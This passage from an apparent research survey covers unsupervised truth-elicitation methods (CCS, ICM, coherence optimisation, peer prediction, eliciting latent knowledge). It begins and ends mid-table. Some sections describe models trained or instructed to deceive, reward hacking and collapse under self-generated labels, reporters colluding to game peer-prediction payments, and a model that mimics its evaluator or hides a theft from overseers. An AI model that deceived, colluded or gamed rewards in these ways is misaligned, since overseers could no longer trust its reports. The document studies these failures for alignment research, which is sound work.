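| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

After training, the probe's probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. They left a sixth model out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained only on the sentiment of Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, which suggests it had found something more general than the tone of a review.

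In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. But correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have confused it rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. They did not test a model that was actively lying.

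The first two rows of the table have the same loss, so CCS does not determine which side of its boundary means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the test-set predictions both ways and reported the higher accuracy. A probe that answered 25% of the questions correctly would therefore count as 75% accurate. Choosing the direction is a single yes-or-no decision, but it requires correct labels. Reporting the higher accuracy also slightly inflates the scores of probes that have learned nothing, since coin flips on 400 questions would average about 52%. Burns and colleagues note that conjunctions could, in principle, settle the direction without labels.

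### Farquhar's proof

The case for CCS rests on the assumption that few features of a model other than truth satisfy its loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly.

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It might assign 1 to questions with an even number of letters and 0 to the rest. Now take a probe that outputs p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two terms are

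[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The loss is as low as it can be, and the probe's answer to every question is h. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, and only one of them gives all the correct answers.

A second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. For any such probe, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on any subset of questions leaves the consistency term unchanged. The confidence term can change, because the original loss slightly favours low probabilities, but it also stays the same in a corrected, symmetrical version that Farquhar and colleagues used. Each question can therefore be reversed separately, whereas in the Dawid–Skene model a developer had to reverse every label together to keep the fit unchanged.

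The theorems show that these probes could exist. But a real probe can only draw a flat boundary through the model's vectors, and most rules about letters would not fit such a boundary. The probe that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the vectors. Truth could be the most prominent feature, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when another feature competes with it.

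"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" (Farquhar et al., 2023) reports tests of CCS and two other unsupervised methods. The first test added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. All three methods predicted the reviews' sentiment no better than chance, and many CCS probes identified the random word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice about each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. In another, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes repeated her wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. The two other methods mostly still answered correctly about companies.

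These probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in the film-review test may only have detected whether two nearby words matched. They still expect the problem to persist if researchers add more consistency checks. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and superstitious people believe. A person's beliefs are fairly consistent whether or not they are true, so a representation of them would pass most of the checks that knowledge passes.

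*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a repair that groups similar pairs of vectors and subtracts the averages within each group, to remove distracting features before the probe looks for truth. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems in which a character endorsed one of the solutions, it did not appreciably improve accuracy.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

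CCS checks each question against its own negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead ask whether the labels of many different questions fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples and then trains the model on those labels. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it looks for the labels with the highest score

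U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is high when the model would confidently predict each example's label from all the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled "true". The number α sets the relative weight of the two parts.

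In one of the paper's illustrations, the model has to label four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The contradiction count requires one "true" in each pair. A model that already has a concept of harmlessness can easily predict "false, true, false, true", because that concept accounts for all four labels. The opposite labels are also free of contradiction, but the model assigns them a lower probability because it has learned from text how people use "true" and "harmless". ICM therefore relies on the ordinary use of words to choose between the two sets of labels, whereas CCS leaves that choice open.

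Without the contradiction count, a useless solution that gives every example the same label can score highest. This happened almost every time in a task that involved judging which of two responses is better. It was rare on TruthfulQA, where removing the count made the results only moderately worse.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
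2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it changes U by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T), where T falls during the search.

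Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. When all eight initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. ICM needed two to four steps per example on average.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources, including benchmark labels (the reference answers that come with each test), and compared the models' accuracy.

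| Task | Benchmark labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Did a man or a woman write this blog post? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

On a fourth task, judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy and training on human labels gave 65.5%. Five people hired for the blog task were right only about 60% of the time. The model had picked up clues that its human supervisors could not use, and ICM is intended for such situations.

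The TruthfulQA result suggests that a pretrained model can separate many myths from the truth even though it has learned to reproduce both. However, the model may have seen some of the benchmark's questions in training. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training data, but they point out that the pretrained model scored only about 60% when simply asked, so it had not memorised the test in a form it could readily use. The surface features that distinguish the benchmark's correct answers may also have helped, since they would make the answers' labels easy to predict from one another.

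They also tried labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors, and these worked less well. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors in ICM's labels are the model's systematic misconceptions, and training on those labels would reinforce them.

To test the limits of ICM, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The method can find only concepts that the model already associates with the wording of the question, so a developer who asks for "true" statements gets whatever the model associates with that word, even if the developer means something else.

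Finally, they used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a reward model on those labels for an assistant built on Claude 4 Sonnet. They scored the assistant with a different reward model, which Anthropic used in production. On average, it matched an assistant trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, perhaps because people label those last two subjects more accurately. People still chose the standard, "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and Wen and colleagues would keep people involved to check that the model interprets such standards as intended.

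### When something is more prominent than truth

Earlier tests of these methods used convenient data, in which true and false examples were balanced, every question had an answer, and no other feature was as prominent as truth. Canavan and colleagues removed these conveniences. They compared CCS and other unsupervised probes with several prompting methods and with probes trained on an easy labelled task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found similarly accurate. In this method, the model repeatedly relabels examples, using its own earlier labels as a guide.

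In one test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The prompt also said that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation in one of the solutions mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and an unusual verb tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is a more prominent feature for the model.

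Another test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with labels for political lean and for factual correctness. Every method tracked political lean when the task was to identify left-wing statements, as it should. But when the task was to identify factually correct statements, every method except certain combinations of many probes still agreed more closely with the lean labels than with the correctness labels. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and may not have known whether many of the statements were accurate, which may explain part of this result. Still, a developer without labels could not tell that a method was tracking political lean, and would train the next model on it in the belief that it was truth.

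The same thing happened with online comments. When the task was to identify sexually explicit ones, all but one of the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods labelled comments by toxicity at least as much as by explicitness.

Canavan and colleagues also measured the methods' overconfidence on the mixture of mathematics problems and political value claims. Their measure is 50% if a method's scores are spread similarly across both kinds of claim, and approaches 100% if the scores for value claims stay in the middle. No method without labels for the task reached 60%, even though some were good at telling correct mathematics from incorrect. CCS failed partly because it separated mathematics from politics instead of true claims from false ones. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic and makes this mistake easier.

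The balance of correct and incorrect solutions in the training set can also matter. If every solution is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. As expected, CCS performed significantly worse on such a set than on a balanced one. But it did as well or better when every solution was incorrect, even though the same reasoning applies.

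These results probably overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, used correct labels to decide which direction meant "true", choosing the one that more often ranked true claims above false ones. Combining many probes, or adding the easy labelled task to CCS, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go unnoticed in real use, since people have most reason to use these methods where they have no labels to check the results.

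### Majority votes as rewards

A simpler consistency check is to ask a model the same question many times. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), by Sheikh Shafayat and others, turns this check into a reward. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the most common final answer becomes the label, and training reinforces the solutions that reached it. The model then writes new solutions, and their most common final answer becomes the next label.

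A simplified calculation shows why this can work at first. Suppose the model writes three solutions, each with probability p of giving the right answer, and all the wrong solutions agree with one another. The right answer wins the vote with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If each round of training moves the model to that probability, a starting probability of 0.6 rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and then 0.90, while one of 0.4 falls to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and then 0.10. Suppose the model initially gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on three-fifths of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. Its average accuracy rises from 52% towards 60%, but training makes it certain of the wrong answer to two-fifths of the questions.

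*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this result. Under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 as training proceeds, whether or not that answer is correct. The vote resembles the one in Condorcet's jury theorem, but the voters are copies of one model, so they share its misconceptions, and training makes them more alike.

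Accuracy can also fall below its starting level. A model that answers "1" to every question is perfectly consistent and earns the full reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, cites a finding by Shafayat and others that training on majority votes can improve a model, but that performance can then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels. Later methods try to delay the collapse, for example by requiring agreement across related questions or taking labels from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. The survey concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

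### Coherence as regularisation

These methods sometimes improve accuracy, even though they seem to use no outside information about what is true. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model got this information earlier, in pretraining.

They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ as

χ = Σₖ log₂ P(aₖ | the answers before it),

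where P comes from a pretrained model. In the ideal case, this is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. In their example, a model has to guess which sauces someone uses. Mustard is the likeliest sauce for burgers, tied with "other", and ketchup is the likeliest for fries, tied in the same way. But 30% of people use mayonnaise for both, while only 17.5% combine mustard with ketchup, so mayonnaise twice is the more coherent pair of answers. ICM's mutual predictability is a close relative that compares each answer with all the others, not just those before it.

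The number −χ is also the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code designed for that model. Preferring coherent answers is therefore a form of *regularisation*, a penalty on complicated solutions that discourages a model from merely memorising its labelled examples. Suppose a set of answers agrees with the correct labels on some share of N randomly chosen examples. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, its accuracy on all the questions differs from that share by at most

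√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 10 percentage points for answers that take 100 bits to describe and about 32 points for answers that take 1,000 bits. With no labelled examples, there is no bound.

Qiu and colleagues therefore call the full pipeline *semi-supervised*, meaning that it combines labelled with unlabelled examples. The search for coherent answers uses no labels, but the vast number of examples the model learned from in pretraining serve as the supervision. Qiu and colleagues also prove that the P closest to the process that generated the data maximises a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases. They acknowledge that a method that maximises a lower bound need not be best in practice, and that they have not compared it with other kinds of regularisation. The equivalence between optimising coherence alone and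 fitting labels with this penalty is only a conjecture.

In the theorem about the best P, "accuracy" means agreement with answers drawn from the process that generated the data. For a pretrained model, that process is people writing text. The theorem therefore supports the claim that coherence helps a model recover what its training text implies, even if the implication is false.

The experiments are small. Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta had already post-trained, repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school-level mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The average run peaked at 45.9%, about halfway through, so more coherence eventually meant less accuracy. A developer would need labels to know when to stop. Qiu and colleagues also had to draw half of the new answers from the original model to prevent collapse.

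A second experiment tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, and also solutions it was told to make wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it read them one at a time. But when Qiu and colleagues measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. They argue that it is much harder for a liar to make many solutions fit together than to make one plausible. They add that the deceptive solutions were written on instruction, and that natural errors or a model trained to deceive might not show the same pattern.

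### The coherent fiction

The standard objection to the coherence theory of truth, that false propositions can cohere with each other, applies to all these methods. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" coheres with some set of propositions, although the bishop died of natural causes. A novelist could invent the trial, the witnesses and the newspaper reports. Similarly, a model could assign a high probability to the claim that astronomers discovered Neptune in 1864 instead of 1846, assign a probability near zero to its negation, and change the dates of the astronomers' letters and diaries to match. It would still pass checks based on negation, conjunction and mutual predictability.

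Coherence theorists usually reply that a belief must cohere with the beliefs people actually hold, and nobody believes the novel. Qiu and colleagues give the machine-learning version of this reply. The search for coherence begins from a pretrained model, and a fiction that contradicts its training text starts with a low score. Moving Neptune's discovery by 18 years would conflict with star charts, biographies and histories of mathematics. Qiu and colleagues expect models that reason better to find less obvious contradictions, but they leave open whether this is enough to pick out a single best set of beliefs.

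This is a convincing reply about Neptune, and ICM's score on TruthfulQA suggests that it also applies to many popular myths. However, the anchor is only as reliable as the text. Krestnikov's small models did not favour the truth over most coherent false rules when the text contained both equally often. A conspiracy theory with its own books, experts and explanations for contrary evidence is such a case. And if almost every source repeats the same mistake, the search for coherence will favour the mistake and may discard the few sources that are correct. A new measurement could correct the error, but it would have to come from outside the model.

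For value claims, some philosophers see coherence as the goal. John Rawls described a process in which people revise their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree, which he called *reflective equilibrium*. Qiu and colleagues present their work as a formal version of this process. They suggest that people recognised that slavery was wrong by noticing that it conflicted with their belief in human rights. But slaveholders could also have removed the conflict by giving up that belief, and some defended slavery by denying that such rights applied to everyone. Similarly, a consistency check would pass both a vegetarian whose equilibrium includes "eating meat is wrong" and a cattle farmer whose equilibrium doesn't.

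## Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Consistency methods mostly compare a model's answers with each other. *Peer prediction* compares answers from several reporters, human or model, and rewards each reporter based on how its answer relates to the others'. It needs no answer key. It tries to make the reports honest, whereas methods that combine conflicting reports take them as given. If the reporters are models, the reward can be used to train them.

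### Paying for prediction instead of agreement

Paying reporters for agreeing with one another, or with the majority vote, can encourage them to lie. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would encourage them to report a good experience.

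Miller and colleagues instead use each rater's report to predict another rater's. A program calculates the probability of each report the second rater could give, based on the first rater's report. It then uses a proper scoring rule to score this prediction against the second rater's actual report.

In their worked example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A good product satisfies 85% of raters and a bad one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied rater should think there is a 54% chance that the next rater is satisfied, so a reward for agreement would again favour a lie. Under peer prediction, the report "dissatisfied" makes the program give a satisfied second rater a probability of 0.54, while the report "satisfied" makes it give 0.71. With a logarithmic score for which higher is better, the dissatisfied rater can expect

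honest report: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

false report: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75.

Honest reporting is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no rater gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The proof assumes that the program and the raters start from the same probabilities. It also assumes that, for a product of a given quality, one rater's experience does not affect another's.

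But honesty is not the only equilibrium. If every rater reports "satisfied" whatever happened, each scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34, compared with an average of about −0.63 when all report honestly. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude to earn more.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The program in that example has to know how often good and bad products satisfy people. Drazen Prelec removed this requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) by asking each person for two things: an answer, and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

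score = ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean.

Suppose 100 people say whether astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 or 1864. Sixty choose 1864 and predict that 90% of people will do the same. Forty choose 1846 but know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 70% will choose 1864. The average prediction is then 81.4% for 1864 and 15.5% for 1846, and the scores are

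1864: ln(0.60 / 0.814) ≈ −0.30

1846: ln(0.40 / 0.155) ≈ 0.95.

The correct answer earns more even though most people got it wrong. MIT News reports that a related rule, which picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on subjects such as state capitals and medical diagnoses.

The payment is meant to elicit sincere answers, even on matters of taste. *Collective Revelation* uses the example of asking people whether they prefer red or white wine. Someone who prefers red can treat that preference as slight evidence that red is popular. White-wine drinkers lack this evidence, so the red-wine drinker expects the average prediction of red's popularity to be too low, which would make "red" score well. The argument assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs about how tastes vary, and Prelec's proof requires an unlimited number of respondents.

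Tests on people support the claim about sincerity. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the made-up items. Paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

A sincere answer can still be false. Suppose 3 people in 100 think the Earth is flat and predict that 5% will agree with them, while the other 97 predict 1%. "Flat" is then nearly three times as common as the average prediction and scores about 1.05, while "round" scores about −0.02. The score cannot distinguish this case, where a fringe belief is more common than others predict, from the Neptune example, where the people with the surprising answer knew about a common mistake.

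### The determinant measure

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, showed how to pay for informative answers without asking anyone for predictions. Two reporters each label a batch of similar claims "true" or "false". A program records how often each combination of labels occurs and calculates the determinant of the resulting two-by-two table:

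D = P(both "true") × P(both "false") − P(only the first says "true") × P(only the second says "true").

The expected payment is proportional to D². In the table below, the first reporter is always honest and the second changes strategy.

| Second reporter's strategy | Both "true" | Only first "true" | Only second "true" | Both "false" | D | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
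| Reverses a random fifth of its labels | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| Always says "true" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every label | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.0225 |

Suppose a reporter says "true" with probability a when it believes a claim and with probability b when it does not. This strategy multiplies the honest determinant by a − b, and so multiplies the payment by (a − b)². An honest reporter has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the largest possible factor of 1. Always saying "true" gives a factor of 0. Reversing every answer means a = 0 and b = 1, which also gives a factor of 1, so it earns the same payment as honesty.

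Kong calls the mechanism *dominantly truthful* because no strategy has a higher expected payment than honest reporting, whatever the other reporters do. But honest reporting may earn no more than dishonest reporting. If everyone else always says "true", for example, the determinant is 0 and both earn nothing.

For yes-or-no labels, the mechanism needs only four claims. Shannon's mutual information, a better-known measure of how much one set of answers reveals about another, would also reward informative reports. But *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that no fixed number of claims gives an exactly unbiased estimate of mutual information.

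### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this reward to language models. One model answers questions, and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge whether the answers are correct. To estimate D², the system splits the questions into two groups, calculates a determinant from the counts in each group and multiplies the two. If two judges' counts in each group of ten are 4, 1, 1 and 4, each determinant is 15 and the reward is 225. The system then raises the probability of the verdicts that earned higher rewards, without changing the models' parameters. It rewards the model that writes the answers according to the judges' majority verdict.

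On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this raised the accuracy of the judges' majority from 70.7% to 87.0%, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 70.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, the method reached only 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. None of the alternatives rewarded the same three judges simply for agreeing with one another, so the results do not show how much the determinant contributed.

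Chen and colleagues avoid reversal by assuming that a starting policy is truthful and keeping each judge close to it. A judge that initially labels most correct answers as correct cannot then drift to the opposite labels.

Chen and colleagues' proof also assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the correct label. They say this holds naturally because the judges run separately, but models that run separately can still share errors. One of the three judges was the model that wrote the answers.

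### Using a weak model to evaluate strong ones

The determinant works only for a small set of possible answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to free text by having a small language model, the *expert*, make the predictions. The expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer twice, with and without seeing another participant's answer to the same question. The participant whose answer served as the clue receives

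ln P(target answer | clue) − ln P(target answer).

If the clue raises the probability of the target answer from 0.2 to 0.6, it earns ln 3, or about 1.1. The participants take turns supplying the clue and the target, and the expert also sees a few earlier questions with both participants' answers. The expert doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. A participant who solves a tricky problem can often tell where others will go wrong, so a knowledgeable answer should be a better clue than an ignorant one.

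Their first theorem shows that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payment. It assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. The second theorem drops this assumption but requires many participants and experts, whose beliefs come from the same population and differ only to a limited extent. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium. In both theorems, a participant is honest if it reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Both theorems cover only a single participant who deviates while everyone else stays honest, not a group that lies together.

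In the training experiment, Qiu, Carroll and Allen first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones, using 120,000 pairs and an expert with 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model grade the answers directly, even a model with 7 billion parameters. However, three of the four participants that supplied the answers were honest, which helped make honest answers predictable. Similar training barely changed Llama models that had not first been trained to deceive, so the experiment shows that the method can restore accuracy to a deceptive model, but not that it can make an ordinary model more truthful.

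The size of the expert matters. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or grader | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
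| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better when the experts were small, and direct grading did better when the graders were large. Qiu, Carroll and Allen suggest that a capable expert gains little from a clue because it can work out the answer by itself, while a weak expert depends on the clue, so a deceptive clue does more damage. That may explain why peer prediction's advantage shrinks as experts grow, but it does not obviously explain why the largest experts gave correct answers lower scores than incorrect ones.

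They also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deliberately deceptive ones. Direct graders did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size ratio was more than 100. The trend was similar for a model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had made misleading by training it on human approval. One exception was a 3-billion-parameter expert that scored an honest 7-billion-parameter model above its deceptive copy on only 44% of questions.

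The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. A developer who uses this reward therefore has to assume something about how many of the models are already honest.

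### When shared errors pay better than the truth

These payments reward a report for helping to predict other reports. Reports that do this tend to be true if the truth is the main thing the reporters' answers have in common. But models trained on similar text also share mistakes, which can make a false report more predictive than a true one.

Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and two models learned from the same faulty almanac, so both mislabel the same fifth of the true claims and the same fifth of the false ones. Their labels always match, so the determinant is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one model then learns the correct labels, the frequencies become 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the determinant falls to 0.15. Correcting all its errors therefore reduces that model's reward by almost two-thirds.

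This does not contradict Kong's theorem, which compares ways of reporting a given belief, not true beliefs with false ones. The theorem also assumes that each reporter has a single private opinion about each claim. But a language model may have learned both the right year for Neptune's discovery and the year in the almanac. If it predicts that the other models will follow the almanac, it can get a higher reward by reporting the almanac's year.

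Reporters can also coordinate on something easier to detect than truth. Kong mentions participants who agree to answer with the first letter of the question, without reading the rest. Suppose two models call a claim "true" whenever it begins with a letter from A to M, and half the claims do. They always agree, and the determinant is again 0.25, higher than the honest reporters' 0.15 in the earlier table. This can happen without any plan, because training would reinforce any shared habit that increases the reward, such as favoring long or hedged answers.

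A few claims with established labels would expose the first-letter rule. Qiu, Carroll and Allen recommend choosing the expert in a similar way, by trying several models on tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This makes a method that otherwise uses no labels depend on some known answers. The check would not reveal a shared misconception unless the labelled claims included it, and success in one subject may not carry over to another. The correlation between average peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

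### Sincere opinions about values

Peer prediction does not require claims to have a truth value. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) gives personal preferences as an example of a subject without ground truth, and Kong's examples include whether people like a restaurant chain. The determinant works even for people with opposite tastes. If a vegetarian and a cattle farmer disagree about 80% of claims about the ethics of food, the frequencies could be 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Each would earn the same as if they agreed about 80% of the claims, and would earn less by answering at random.

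*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that the surprising-popularity rule can be applied to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion, because nobody has to learn the truth afterwards. The rule can produce an answer to "Is eating meat wrong?", but treating that answer as more likely to be true assumes that people with moral knowledge are also better at predicting what others will say, as those who knew the right year for Neptune were. Testing this assumption requires already having some correct moral labels. Without the assumption, the payment can at most give a developer sincere opinions about eating meat, and the developer still has to decide how to turn them into a label.

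## Rewarding honesty instead of truth

If a reward can secure only sincere opinions about eating meat, a developer might settle for rewarding the model on every subject for reporting what it believes. Nobody would then have to decide whether the belief is true. This is attractive for disputed claims, since two models could contradict each other about minimum wages and both be honest. But to reward honesty, the developer has to find out what the model believes.

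### Two definitions

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines truthfulness and honesty with causal models. A causal model is a network of variables, such as rainfall, wind and sunshine, that specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. One model describes the actual environment, and another, which may be wrong, represents the AI system's beliefs about it. Suppose the system is asked for the value of a variable Y and answers y after observing information o.

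- The answer is truthful if Y = y in the actual environment.
- The answer is honest if P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′, where P comes from the system's own model.

An honest answer is the system's best guess. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to 1846 as the year of Neptune's discovery, 0.35 to 1864, and the rest to other years. Its honest answer is "1846", even though it assigns a probability of 0.6 to that answer being wrong. In the Scientist AI proposal, an honest report is instead a probability. Friedl and colleagues chose answers without stated probabilities partly because current language models mostly answer that way.

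In their example of an honest mistake, a football referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time. If the assistants wrongly report an offside and he repeats their call, he is honest but untruthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect assistants but believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is honest too, but his error comes from a bad model of the world.

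### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may know things that its developers do not. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train such a model to report what it knows. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the theft, but the people see only what looks like the diamond. They want to be able to ask the system whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer.

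The payments in peer prediction do not solve this problem, because a deployed model receives no reward for its answers. Training has to produce a model that stays honest when nobody is scoring it, including on questions nobody could score.

Developers cannot directly reward a model for answering as it believes, because they have no reliable way to read its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues therefore consider the natural substitute of rewarding true answers and hoping that honesty results. Their first theorem gives this approach some support. It states that if a system is capable enough and well enough informed, its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones.

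"Capable" here means the system gives nearly the best possible answers even after the environment changes. For example, if a wind gauge jams and always reads zero, a capable weather reporter stops relying on it and estimates the wind from other measurements. "Well informed" means the system's observations make one answer almost certain to be correct. The theorem also assumes that the best answer depends on the state of the world and that answering affects only the reward. It holds for "almost all" environments that meet these conditions.

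The proof builds on a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that a system can perform this well only if its causal model is nearly accurate. In a fully accurate model, the true answer would have a probability of 1 given the observations. If the error in the system's probabilities is below 0.5, the system gives the true answer a probability above 0.5, which makes it the system's best guess.

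The information requirement is hard to meet. Today's observations cannot establish whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow, so even the most capable forecaster can give an honest forecast that turns out to be false. An honest answer about minimum wages can also be false as long as the evidence is consistent with more than one answer.

### The evaluation simulator

In practice, an evaluator decides which answers count as true, and the evaluator can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and the developer wants the model to catch faults too subtle for the engineer. The table compares two ways the model could turn out, assuming it can detect all the faults.

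| Program | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious fault | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
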